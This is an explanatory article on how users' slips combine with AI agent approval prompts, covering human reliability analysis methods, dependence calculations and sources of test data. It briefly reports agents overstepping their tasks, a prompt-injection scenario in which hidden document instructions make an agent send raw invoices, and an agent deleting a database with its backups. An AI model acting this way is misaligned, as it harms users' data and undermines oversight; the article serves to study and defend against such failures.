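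Protections that did not depend on the trader's attention prevented a much larger loss. Before the second pop-up, limits that no trader could override had stopped $248 billion of the order. The trading program then spread the sales over the day, and further controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. By then, the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The company lost $48 million.

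Agents' prompts can fail in the same ways, by giving a warning that applies equally to ordinary actions or by burying an important fact in a long list. But three people examined a single Citibank payment, whereas an agent's user may review hundreds of prompts a day without anyone else checking them. Citibank could also ask known lenders to return the money, but a user can't recover a deleted file that has no backup. Agents have one advantage, since they usually have the user's request in plain words. An agent could compare "pay $7.8 million in interest" with a payment of $894 million and point out the difference, though this doesn't help if the slip is in the request.

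### Which protection catches which slip

| Protection | Slips it can catch | Slips it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Any slip the user notices in time | Irreversible actions, such as sending a secret to a stranger | Storage for old versions |
| Delayed execution | Slips the user notices moments later, such as a message sent too soon | Slips the user notices after the delay | Correct actions wait too |
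| Preview of effects | Wrong targets and amounts; misunderstood commands | Anything in a preview the user doesn't read | Reading time |
| Typing the target's name | Habitual clicks; wrong item in a list | A wrong target the user believes is right | Several seconds of typing |
| Fewer, better-chosen prompts | Approval by habit | Harmful actions that no longer bring up a prompt | Errors in choosing what to ask |

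Undo takes users little effort until they need it, but they have to notice the problem to use it. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes introduced an error that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the error in only 28 of 71 tasks, and in 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they were confident in the result. These were the agent's errors, but a user who doesn't know about their own slip has the same difficulty. Backups also need protection from the agent, as the DataTalks.Club deletion showed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would let users save their attention for actions that can't be undone.

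There is less evidence for delayed execution. In the London case, gradual selling gave the trader time to cancel, but one case can't show how many slips a delay would catch. A short delay is a minor nuisance when sending an email but a serious one for an agent that runs hundreds of commands in sequence.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests previews more directly. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to put the raw invoices in the file, so a prompt asking the user to approve sending that file to the auditor looks harmless. The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

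| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, the user's original instruction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Volunteers who see an unsafe request every other time are also likely to be more alert than a developer who sees one a month. The London trader had a preview of the total and approved it anyway. The preview of effects also took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, or nearly half an hour over 100 prompts.

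Typing the target's name is harder to do by habit than clicking. In a randomized trial published in 2013, Jason Adelman and colleagues had some clinicians re-enter details identifying the patient before placing orders. Re-entering the details lowered the odds of a wrong-patient order by about 40%, while confirming the patient's identity with a click lowered them by about 16%. Typing the name wouldn't help someone who has confused two databases and believes the live one is called "test", because that person will type the wrong name.

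A photograph of the patient may achieve something similar without extra work. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of a cancelled and re-entered order in a children's hospital system. The study was observational, so other differences between patients with and without photographs could explain part of the effect. An agent could similarly show a folder's date and a few of its files next to the folder's name.

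Removing harmless approval prompts, which should in theory leave people more attention for the rest, didn't improve blocking in one study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. People who had to approve all 18 blocked 59.6% of those 7, while people who saw only 10 prompts, including all 7, blocked 53.9%. However, 18 prompts may be too few to form a habit of approving without reading. Some approvals were also probably deliberate. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

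Developers are now replacing many approval prompts with automated review. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while testers blocked 13.6%. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, the automated reviewer reduced 720 interruptions to 3.

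This protects well against an agent that oversteps, but much less well against the user's own slips. Both companies' reviewers judge an action partly by what the user asked for, and OpenAI's approves some risky actions because the user explicitly requested them. In the earlier example of the mistyped invoice folder, a reviewer would have good reason to approve the deletion. Without the prompt, the user also loses a chance to notice the wrong year before the files are deleted.

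### Whether agent benchmarks include these slips

No published agent benchmark seems to inject misclicks, and the closest tests cover other problems. *AgentHijack* (2026) tests how agents cope with common faults in their environment. OS-BLIND, the benchmark in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), uses harmless instructions that lead to harm because of the environment or the agent's own actions. For example, a task may lead to a phishing site, or the agent may forward a document containing passwords.

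Careless approvals have received slightly more attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates a session of ten tasks in which each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate of successful attacks was 0.31 per session, of which 0.25 came from actions that no longer needed approval. The rate at which users tire is an assumption, and changing it changes which policy works best. The test also concerns attackers, not users' slips. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a simulated user approves, declines or defers requests according to fixed rules, and never approves one through inattention.

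A more realistic simulated user could approve most prompts without checking them, and check fewer as the session goes on. Anthropic's figures are a rough starting point. In them, approval of a dangerous command rose from about 83% early in a session to 95% after 50 prompts. Misclicks are even easier to simulate, because a test program can replace the user's intended file with the next one in the list. A realistic misclick rate is harder to choose, because the best measurements come from hospital software and there seem to be none for people using agents.

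## Estimating slip probabilities with human reliability analysis

Testers who want to simulate slips at a realistic rate usually have no count of real slips to base it on. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have the same problem, because serious accidents are too rare to show how often operators make each error. They use human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for identifying the errors people could make in a task and estimating the probability of each.

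HRA began in weapons work. Alan Swain set out an early version in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963) at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. He and a colleague, Henry Guttmann, later estimated operators' errors for WASH-1400, the US government's 1975 study of reactor accidents. Readers could not easily see where the estimates came from, so the two men published the method and the numbers as a draft for comment, the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). Sandia National Laboratories' final edition followed in 1983. Engineers know the method as THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction.

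THERP suits the study of honest users because it leaves out sabotage. Swain and Guttmann write about people who "intend to do the correct thing but sometimes fail". But their definition of error covers more than slips. It also includes ignoring a written procedure because another way seems better, which Reason would call a mistake or a violation.

### The steps of a THERP analysis

An analyst starts by breaking the task into steps. To have an AI agent delete a test database, for example, a programmer has to choose the database, type its name, read the agent's plan, approve the command and check the result. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes how to carry out such an analysis as part of a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure probabilities of people and equipment into the probability of an accident.

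The analyst then lists what could go wrong at each step. Swain and Guttmann use five categories: leaving out an action, doing it incorrectly, adding an extra one, doing things in the wrong order, and acting too early or too late. With small changes, the list also works for people who use AI systems.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | The user leaves out "from before 2020" |
| Repetition | The user sends a payment request twice because the first seemed to stall |
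| Wrong order | The user has the agent delete the old copy before making the new one |
| Wrong object | The user names the live database instead of the test one |
| Wrong amount | The user types 500 for 50 |

No list of possible slips will be complete. Swain and Guttmann call unneeded actions "the weak link in human reliability analysis", because nobody can foresee every harmful thing a person might do that the task doesn't require. An analyst can only look for the actions that would do the most damage.

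Each error on the list needs a base probability. Ideally this comes from a count of real errors, but large counts exist for only a few slips, such as typing errors. Without a count, the analyst borrows a figure from a task that makes similar demands on people, even if the equipment looks different. Swain and Guttmann's general figure for leaving out a step or doing it wrongly is 0.003 per opportunity. They usually give a range as well. For example, "0.01 (0.002 to 0.02)" means their best estimate is 0.01 and they see about a 10% chance that the true value lies outside the range.

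The hospital research on wrong-patient orders offers a rough check on the handbook's figure of 0.003 for a wrong-object slip at a computer. The recorded rates are under 0.001 overall and perhaps 0.002 in emergency departments, and they leave out errors that nobody corrected. The handbook's figure is therefore at least of the right order of magnitude for one modern task it was not written for.

Next, the analyst adjusts the base probability for conditions such as time pressure or a confusing screen, and for dependence, where one error can make another more likely. Finally, the analyst accounts for recovery, the chance that somebody notices the error and undoes it in time.

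Recovery is often much less likely than designers expect. Swain and Guttmann considered an operator who walks round a plant once a shift, without a checklist, looking for anything unusual. They estimated that on each walk the operator would miss a fairly obvious problem, such as a valve in the wrong position, nine times out of ten. They thought so because the inspection is passive and the operator doesn't expect to find anything wrong. Both are also true of a user reading an agent's approval prompts. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command in an experiment, 86% of testers approved it, which is close to Swain and Guttmann's estimate.

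An analyst draws the results as a tree in which each step branches into success and failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence of events, and adding the probabilities of the paths that end in the accident gives the probability of the accident.

### How conditions change a probability

In HRA, a performance shaping factor is any condition that raises or lowers the probability of an error. The best-known methods differ mainly in how they turn these conditions into numbers.

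HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is a quick method that the British engineer Jeremy Williams developed in the mid-1980s. The analyst picks the closest match from a short list of generic tasks, each with its own base probability, and then picks the conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect. The analyst judges what proportion of the maximum applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

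error probability = base probability × the product, over all conditions, of [(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1]

A condition's bracket ranges from 1, if the condition doesn't apply, to its maximum effect, if it applies fully. In a common teaching example, an inexperienced operator has to close off a bypass in a plant that may soon shut down. The base probability of failure is 0.003. The conditions, with their bracket values, are inexperience (1.8), having to do the opposite of a familiar technique (6.0), misjudging the danger (3.4), conflicting goals (2.2) and low morale (1.12). Multiplying the base probability by these values gives 0.27, so the operator would fail about one time in four.

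That answer depends heavily on judgement. If another analyst decided that the opposite-technique condition applied half as strongly, its bracket would fall from 6.0 to 3.5 and the result from 0.27 to 0.16. The multiplication can also produce probabilities above 1. HEART's base probability for a routine task that a practised person does quickly is 0.02. A shortage of time multiplies this by up to 11, and having no obvious way to reverse an unintended action multiplies it by up to 8. A hurried user of an agent without an undo function could face both conditions at full strength, and the formula would give 1.76.

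SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), includes a correction for this. A step-by-step guide from the NRC divides the method into five stages. The analyst decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both, rates the performance shaping factors, calculates the adjusted probability, accounts for dependence, and checks the result against a minimum value. The base probability is 0.01 for diagnosis, which means working out what is going on, and 0.001 for action. There are eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the equipment, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, and *C* is the product of all eight. The probability is normally the base multiplied by *C*, but if three or more factors make things worse, the analyst uses:

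error probability = (base × *C*) ÷ (base × (*C* − 1) + 1)

Suppose a new user has to work out which of several similar databases is safe to delete. For diagnosis errors, SPAR-H's tables assign multipliers of 10 for low experience, 5 for high complexity and 10 for a poorly designed screen, so the combined multiplier *C* is 500. The formula raises the probability of an error from 0.01 to 5 ÷ 5.99, or about 0.83. It multiplies the odds of an error, turning 1 to 99 into 500 to 99, so no multiplier can push the probability above 1. Multiplying the probability itself would give 0.01 × 500 = 5, which is impossible.

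The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces most of the numbers in SPAR-H back to THERP. Similar answers from the two methods may only mean that both repeat the same judgement from around 1980.

### What IDHEAS changes

The NRC's newer method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), starts from the ways in which thinking can fail. The analyst considers five activities: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating with other teams. A separate calculation covers the chance that people run out of time. If *P*t is the probability of running out of time and *P*c is the probability of a failure in one of the five activities, then:

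error probability = 1 − (1 − *P*t) × (1 − *P*c)

For someone designing an AI product, the main benefit of distinguishing types of failure is that it helps in choosing a remedy. A user who never looks at the database name in an approval prompt has failed to detect it, so larger type or a typed confirmation may help. A user who reads the name but believes that "orders_main" is the test copy has failed to understand it, and will confidently type the wrong name when asked to confirm. SPAR-H would probably put both problems under one rating for a poor screen.

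IDHEAS-ECA, the version of IDHEAS for assessing particular events, also adds the effects of most conditions, whereas HEART multiplies them. Suppose a user is tired, hurried and working in an unfamiliar tool, and each condition alone would triple the error probability. HEART would multiply the probability by 27, but the additive rule would multiply it by only 7 (1 + 2 + 2 + 2). A developer could find out which rule fits AI users better with a fairly small experiment that tests each condition alone and then all of them together.

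### When one error makes another more likely

Two checks that each fail 1% of the time will both fail once in 10,000 times only if their failures are independent. Swain and Guttmann considered assuming independence one of the easiest ways to underestimate risk. In their example, a technician calibrates three safety instruments with the same test equipment. If the technician miscalibrated each instrument independently with probability 0.01, all three would be wrong once in a million times. But there is also a 0.01 probability that the test equipment is set up wrongly, which would make every instrument appear to need the same adjustment and could lead the technician to miscalibrate all three.

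Swain and Guttmann then estimated how soon the technician would become suspicious. They supposed that half of the faulty setups call for small adjustments and half for large ones. After a small adjustment to the first instrument, the technician carries on. When the second also needs one, the technician rechecks the equipment nine times out of ten. Large adjustments arouse suspicion at once in 90% of cases, and in 99% of the remaining cases when the second instrument also seems wrong. The probability of miscalibrating all three is therefore:

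0.01 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0005

That is about 500 times the estimate for independent errors, and small adjustments account for 99% of it. Like plausible wrong inputs, small adjustments are dangerous because they are too ordinary to attract attention.

Analysts rarely know a task well enough to reason it through like this, so THERP also has general formulas. The analyst starts with *N*, the probability of an error when nothing has gone wrong before it, then judges how closely the step depends on an earlier error and uses the matching formula to replace *N* with a higher figure. SPAR-H uses the same formulas.

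| Dependence on the earlier error | Probability of the later error | If *N* = 0.003 | If *N* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| High | (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each formula raises the probability part of the way from *N* to 1. The formula for moderate dependence raises it one-seventh of the way, since (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 equals *N* + (1 − *N*) ÷ 7. When *N* is small, the result is about 0.15, so it depends far more on the judged level of dependence than on *N*.

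Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions because they gave believable answers, not because they had measured them. They first tried a logarithmic scale, but at low dependence it gave a joint probability of only 0.00004 for two successive errors with a probability of 0.003 each, which they found unrealistically small. They also tried dividing the range between the independent error probability and 1 into quarters, but rejected this because the results for low dependence differed too much from those for no dependence. They doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem.

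The rule also can't represent an error that makes later errors less likely, because none of THERP's formulas can produce a figure below *N*. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) compares the rule with the full range of dependence in probability theory, in which an error can also make a later success more likely. For example, a user who has just deleted the wrong file may read the next ten prompts very carefully.

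Two errors can also go together without either causing the other. In an appendix to Swain and Guttmann's handbook, the statistician Robert Easterling recommends working out the joint probability separately for each set of conditions and then averaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users are tired for one request in ten. When alert, they name the wrong database with probability 0.002 and approve a wrong command with probability 0.02. When tired, the figures are 0.012 and 0.32. The overall averages are 0.003 and 0.05. But slips cluster in the tired sessions, when users also approve carelessly, so the probability that a user who has slipped goes on to approve the command is:

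(0.9 × 0.002 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.012 × 0.32) ÷ 0.003 = 0.14

This is nearly three times the average approval rate, even though naming the wrong database did not make the user careless. A developer who measures slips in one group of sessions and approvals in another would miss the effect.

According to the NRC, earlier models judged dependence by what two actions have in common. The NRC's newer approach, IDHEAS, requires more explanation from the analyst, who works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action and which kinds of failure this makes more likely. For instance, when a user names the wrong database, the approval prompt shows the name the user has just typed. The name looks familiar, so the user is less likely to detect the error. An analyst using IDHEAS could explain why also showing the date of the last customer order would weaken this link.

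### A worked example

A programmer with a test database and a live one wants an agent to delete the test database. All the numbers in this example are invented, but the method of adjusting for dependence is an existing one.

| Event | Probability | Where a real figure could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The user names the live database by accident | 0.003 | HRA, corrected later from usage logs |
| The agent proposes the deletion without questioning it | 0.4 | Tests of the agent |
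| The user approves the command | 0.05 if independent, 0.19 under moderate dependence | HRA, or experiments with users |
| No usable backup exists | 0.1 | Attempts to restore backups |

If the events are independent, the probability of losing the live database for good is 0.003 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 6 in a million requests. With moderate dependence between the user's slip and the approval, it is about 22 in a million.

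The agent's term is a conditional failure rate, which is how often the system fails once the slip has occurred. HRA can't supply it, because its tables describe people. A tester can measure it by giving the agent a few hundred requests that name the live database when the user's other messages make clear that they meant the test one, along with others that have no such clue. AI testing can't measure how often people name the wrong database, because the tester put the error there. Multiplying the slip probability from HRA by the failure rate from testing gives an estimate of risk.

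Moderate dependence is probably too optimistic here. Under SPAR-H's guidance, dependence is based on whether the same people perform both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether there is any new information between them. By these criteria, dependence would be high or even complete, because the user who types the wrong name also approves the command seconds later on the same screen. The figure of 0.05 is also far below the rate at which testers approved the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. These choices change the estimate twentyfold.

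| Assumption about the approval | Probability that the user approves | Permanent losses per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the slip | 0.05 | 6 |
| Moderate dependence | 0.19 | 22 |
| High dependence | 0.53 | 63 |
| Same rate as Anthropic's testers | 0.86 | 103 |
| Complete dependence | 1 | 120 |

The user's errors may also depend on the agent's. If the agent fails to question a request because nothing in the conversation hints at an error, the user will probably find nothing odd in the approval prompt either. A tester who measures the approval rate on all cases, rather than only on those the agent missed, will therefore make the combination look safer than it is. Backups may not be independent of the deletion either. In the DataTalks.Club case, the command that deleted the database also deleted its automatic backups. If that could happen here, the last term would be close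 to 1 instead of 0.1, and every figure in the table would rise about tenfold.

The calculation is still useful when nobody knows the probability of the original slip. If better training lowers the agent's failure rate from 0.4 to 0.2, losses halve. If a protected backup lowers the chance of having no copy from 0.1 to 0.01, losses fall by nine-tenths. These reductions are the same whether users name the wrong database three times in a thousand or three times in ten thousand, because the slip rate cancels out when losses before and after the change are compared.

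### How far to trust the estimates

Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that most of their probabilities are either extrapolations from other tasks, some only loosely related, or their own best judgement. They called the reliance on judgement "a regrettable state of affairs". Using an analogy from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, they compared their handbook to a book of surgery for a ship's captain, who can do quite a lot with it but needs a surgeon for some operations.

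The people in the handbook also differ from most users of AI. They are trained, they follow written procedures, and supervisors check some of their work. Swain and Guttmann claimed to predict reliability only for tasks that people are adequately trained to do, and they listed the use of computer systems and video readouts among the tasks they had not studied. A person who opens a chatbot at home usually has no training and no procedure to follow. An analyst can raise the probabilities to allow for this, but has to guess by how much until somebody measures the difference.

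In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan tested the accuracy of these estimates by having 30 British assessors use THERP, HEART or a third method to estimate 30 error probabilities that were already known. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and fewer than half were within a factor of three. No method clearly beat the others. If the true probability is 0.003, an estimate within a factor of ten can be anywhere from 0.0003 to 0.03.

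Analysts also disagree. In the International HRA Empirical Study, several teams predicted how reactor crews would perform in a simulator in Halden, Norway, and researchers compared the predictions with what the crews did. In a later American study, more than one team applied each method, and teams using the same method sometimes reached quite different probabilities, partly because they had different ideas of what would make the task hard. Reviews of the methods can't settle such disagreements. The NRC compared HRA methods with its own guide to good practice, which helps to show how thorough each method is but not whether its probabilities are right.

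A hundred runs of an agent with a true failure rate of 0.4 will usually give a result between 0.3 and 0.5, while the estimate of the human slip rate may be wrong by a factor of ten. After the first few hundred runs, more tests of the agent barely improve the accuracy of the final figure, so the money would be better spent on finding out what users do.

Some critics go further and question the idea of human error itself. Erik Hollnagel, who developed the rival method CREAM, argues that people's actions depend so much on context that it makes little sense to give each action its own error probability and then adjust it. The same flexible habits that sometimes lead to accidents also explain why work usually goes well. Sidney Dekker argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that an error is a symptom of trouble deeper in a system, and that investigators tend to apply the word once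 they know the outcome.

HRA's founders, Swain and Guttmann, agreed with part of this. They defined an error as an action outside the limits a system can tolerate, with "no connotation of blame", and held that most errors in a power station come from poor procedures, equipment and management. They recommended changing the work before blaming anyone. HRA practitioners also read their critics. NRC slides on HRA recommend Dekker's book and one that Hollnagel co-edited, along with Reason's *Human Error*.

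But Hollnagel's objection is about prediction as well as blame. If error rates depend mostly on context, a base probability from one setting may be a poor guide to another, however carefully an analyst adjusts it. This is a serious problem for analysts who borrow numbers from power stations, but less of one if they measure slips in the product where they occur.

Dekker's point about hindsight applies less to slips than to other errors. A user who meant the test database and typed the live one would call it an error at once, whatever happened next, because they judge it against their own intention. The point is more relevant to approvals. Someone who skims a prompt after seeing 500 harmless ones has adapted sensibly to a system that interrupts too often. Recording this as a human error with a probability of 0.86 helps predict losses, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the user is what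 needs to change.

### Ranking risks and learning from logs

Defenders of HRA reply that an estimate too rough to state a risk can still be good enough to compare options. Swain and Guttmann considered their own numbers adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant. Kirwan's results support this to some extent, since most of the assessors' estimates rose and fell with the true values. Errors of this size will usually leave a hundredfold difference between two slips visible, but they will usually hide a twofold difference unless the uncertain terms cancel, as they do in the comparison of backups and training.

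Software companies can also correct their estimates much faster than nuclear operators can, because millions of people may use the same product. An analyst could treat the handbook's 0.003 as 3 slips observed in 1,000 requests. If researchers then find 40 slips in 5,000 real requests, the combined estimate is (3 + 40) ÷ (1,000 + 5,000), or about 0.007. The real data count five times as much as the handbook's figure, and after 50,000 real requests that figure would barely affect the estimate.

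Slips are hard to recognise. To measure a slip rate of 0.003 to within about 30%, researchers need roughly 43 slips, and so about 14,000 requests for which they know what the user meant. Asking 14,000 users would be expensive. Developers can find some slips cheaply by searching logs, as hospitals do for wrong-patient orders, but these searches find only the slips that users noticed. A developer could interview a small sample of users to estimate how many slips the logs miss, then correct the count.

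Little published work applies HRA to users of AI in this way. Most research that combines HRA with language models uses the models to do the analyst's job. KRAIL, a system from 2024, uses language models with IDHEAS to partly automate the calculation of base error probabilities. This could make analyses cheaper and perhaps more consistent, but they still cover errors by plant operators rather than AI users.

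In 2020 Marilia Ramos and colleagues published the nearest extension, a method for analysing failures of autonomous ships that involve both the software and the people who supervise it from shore. They list the tasks of the human and the software side by side, so that an analyst can trace how a failure in one affects the other. An analyst could treat an agent and its user similarly, with the agent's question and the user's answer as linked tasks. The link matters because the agent's behaviour changes how likely the user is to make an error. Zheng and colleagues found that people who have answered a clarifying question accept faulty results more readily. A developer who makes an agent ask more questions should therefore measure the approval rate again.

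## Choosing which slips to test

A conditional failure rate covers one kind of slip. To find out how well a system copes with slips in general, a tester has to combine the rates for many kinds and give the common ones more weight:

overall failure rate = the sum, over all kinds of slip, of (share of all slips × conditional failure rate)

The result is the chance that the system fails once a user has slipped. Multiplying it by the number of slips per request gives failures per request.

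Software engineers have long used sums of this kind. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that they apply to language models too. Zhao also argues that a reliability figure is meaningful only for a stated group of users, because two groups can run into the same system's faults at very different rates. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Likewise, fixing how a system handles one common slip can do more good than fixing how it handles a hundred rare ones.

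### Testing in proportion to use

John Musa, an engineer at Bell Labs, developed a way to choose tests by how people use a system. His *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) introduces the operational profile, a list of everything users do with a system and how often they do it. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives an example in which 500 test cases are divided among the operations of a call-forwarding service. Processing a fax call made up 17% of use, so it received 85 test cases. Testers then give extra weight to operations that are rare but critical.

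Musa found that the figures were usually easier to get than engineers expected. Companies often had them from an earlier release or from the product's business case. Musa considered a rough profile far better than none. A 2021 paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describes this kind of testing as established practice that industry standards support.

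A profile can change the result greatly. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user who needs both skills equally often would get a correct answer 73% of the time, while a user who needs the first skill nine times out of ten would get a correct answer 87% of the time.

To adapt the method to slips, a tester would list kinds of slip instead of operations. The share of each kind is harder to find, because no business case includes how often customers will name the wrong folder. The tester also has to decide how finely to divide the list. Within each operation, Musa chose among the possible variants with equal probability. That would work badly for slips, since someone who means "Invoices_2024" is much more likely to type "Invoices_2025" than "Invoices_1987". Small variations that don't matter to people can also affect a language model.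 Zhao cites an experiment in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A single test with a wrong folder name is therefore a poor guide to how a system will handle other wrong folder names.

### Where test slips can come from

| Source | What it represents | What it misses | Does the tester know what the user meant? |
|---|---|---|---|
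| Usage logs | Slips that real users made and then corrected | Slips nobody noticed; users who don't share their logs | Only if the user's next steps reveal it |
| Observed users | Slips people make during set tasks, noticed or not | Rare slips; long habit and real stakes | Yes, because the researcher set the task |
| Rule-based error generators | Chosen errors at a chosen rate | Any error the rules leave out; natural frequencies | Yes |
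| Simulated users | Whole conversations, including answers to an agent's questions | Much human carelessness, impatience and false memory | Yes, if the simulator's instructions state it |
| Automated search | Inputs that make the system fail | How often anybody enters them | Yes, if the search starts from a known intention |

Only the first two sources can show how often people make a slip, but the other three can supply many more test cases.

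### What logs reveal

An edited message is the clearest trace of a slip in a log. If a user asks an agent to delete Invoices_2025, stops it, and resends the message with "2024", the log contains both the slip and, most likely, the intention. A tester can turn the two messages into a test case. A user who undoes an action and immediately repeats it on a neighbouring file leaves similar evidence, like the cancelled and re-entered orders that hospitals search for. A reply such as "No, the other Anna" is weaker evidence, because the assistant may have chosen the wrong Anna even though the request was clear.

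Researchers who search chat logs have mostly looked for complaints about the assistant. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts negative feedback into four types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. The rephrasing label doesn't distinguish users who are repairing a slip from those who are working around the model's error or changing their minds. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) collects requests to change an answer, including requests to redo it under a changed instruction, which is where a corrected slip would appear. But it tells its labelling model that "a wrong case is worse than a missed one". That rule suits collecting clean test cases, but using it to count slips would give too low a number.

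Inferring what users had in mind is difficult even for careful readers. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) looked for users' false beliefs about what a chatbot can do in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. In a trial with 29 conversations, agreement between the people labelling them was only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They couldn't agree, for instance, on whether a user who asks if a program "works" believes that the chatbot can run it. The researchers then kept only eight misconceptions that leave clear traces in the text, such as a web address given to a chatbot with no web access. A language model screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming and flagged 754, and the researchers' own check found one of the eight misconceptions in 450 of those. The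 study covered mistakes rather than slips, but a slip that produces a plausible input leaves even less evidence in the text.

### Slips that users never notice

A user who doesn't notice a slip has no reason to edit, undo or complain. The nearest measurement covers the AI's errors rather than users' slips. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it found some kind of failure in 62,557. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 12%, the user's reaction showed the failure, and the other 9% were mixed.

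The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object to the answer. In longer conversations, users left 50% of failures unmentioned. The WildChat answers also date from 2023 and 2024. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because those exchanges contain no reply from the user.

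The 50% figure is therefore more useful for estimating what logs miss, though nobody has measured the same thing for users' own slips. Users could well leave a larger share of their slips unmentioned, because a user who believes they asked for the right thing may not check whether they did.

Logs also distort the mix of slips. Suppose users notice visible errors five times as often as plausible wrong inputs. If plausible wrong inputs make up 2% of logged slips, they make up about 9% of the slips users made. A tester who copied the log's proportions would give too little weight to the slips hardest for a system to catch.

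### Privacy

Chat logs contain medical questions, work documents and private letters, so outside researchers can seldom get them. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations and IP addresses. The chatbot had no tools, so the collection has no cases where an agent, for example, deleted the wrong folder. People who agree to such terms may also use a chatbot differently from a company's lawyers or a hospital's nurses.

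*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used stricter protections for 1,726 conversations with chatbots that teachers had set up. Teachers and users consented to the research, the team replaced personal information with placeholders, and other researchers will have to sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

Replacing personal details in published logs with placeholders protects people's privacy but can hide slips. If a user writes to the wrong Anna and the log shows only a marker for a name in both messages, readers can't see the slip. The same can happen with account numbers, dates and addresses, which are some of the details where slips do the most harm. A developer can partly avoid this by searching the original logs inside its own systems and publishing only the number of slips of each kind, but outsiders would then have to trust the count.

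### Watching people work

Researchers who give people set tasks know what each person was trying to do, so they can count slips that the person never noticed. The main difficulty is that most slips are rare. As calculated earlier, measuring a slip rate of 0.003 to within about 30% takes roughly 14,000 requests. For the memory experiment in *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026), Leong, Tomlin and Linzen paid participants $8 for a session of about 14 minutes. If each participant could make ten requests to an assistant in such a session, the study would need 1,400 people and cost about $11,000 in fees. A large developer can easily afford that. Measuring a slip a hundred times rarer to the same relative precision would cost over a million dollars, so logs are the only practical source for the rarest slips.

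More demanding tasks cost more per request. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked participants to complete four customer-service conversations and expected this to take 35 to 40 minutes.

Paid participants are also slightly unrepresentative of real users. They may be more careless because they are playing a role and have nothing of their own to lose, or more careful because somebody is watching. Leong and colleagues also followed the usual practice of excluding people who failed an attention check, which removed 40 of 241 participants. A study of slips that did this would exclude some of the people most likely to slip.

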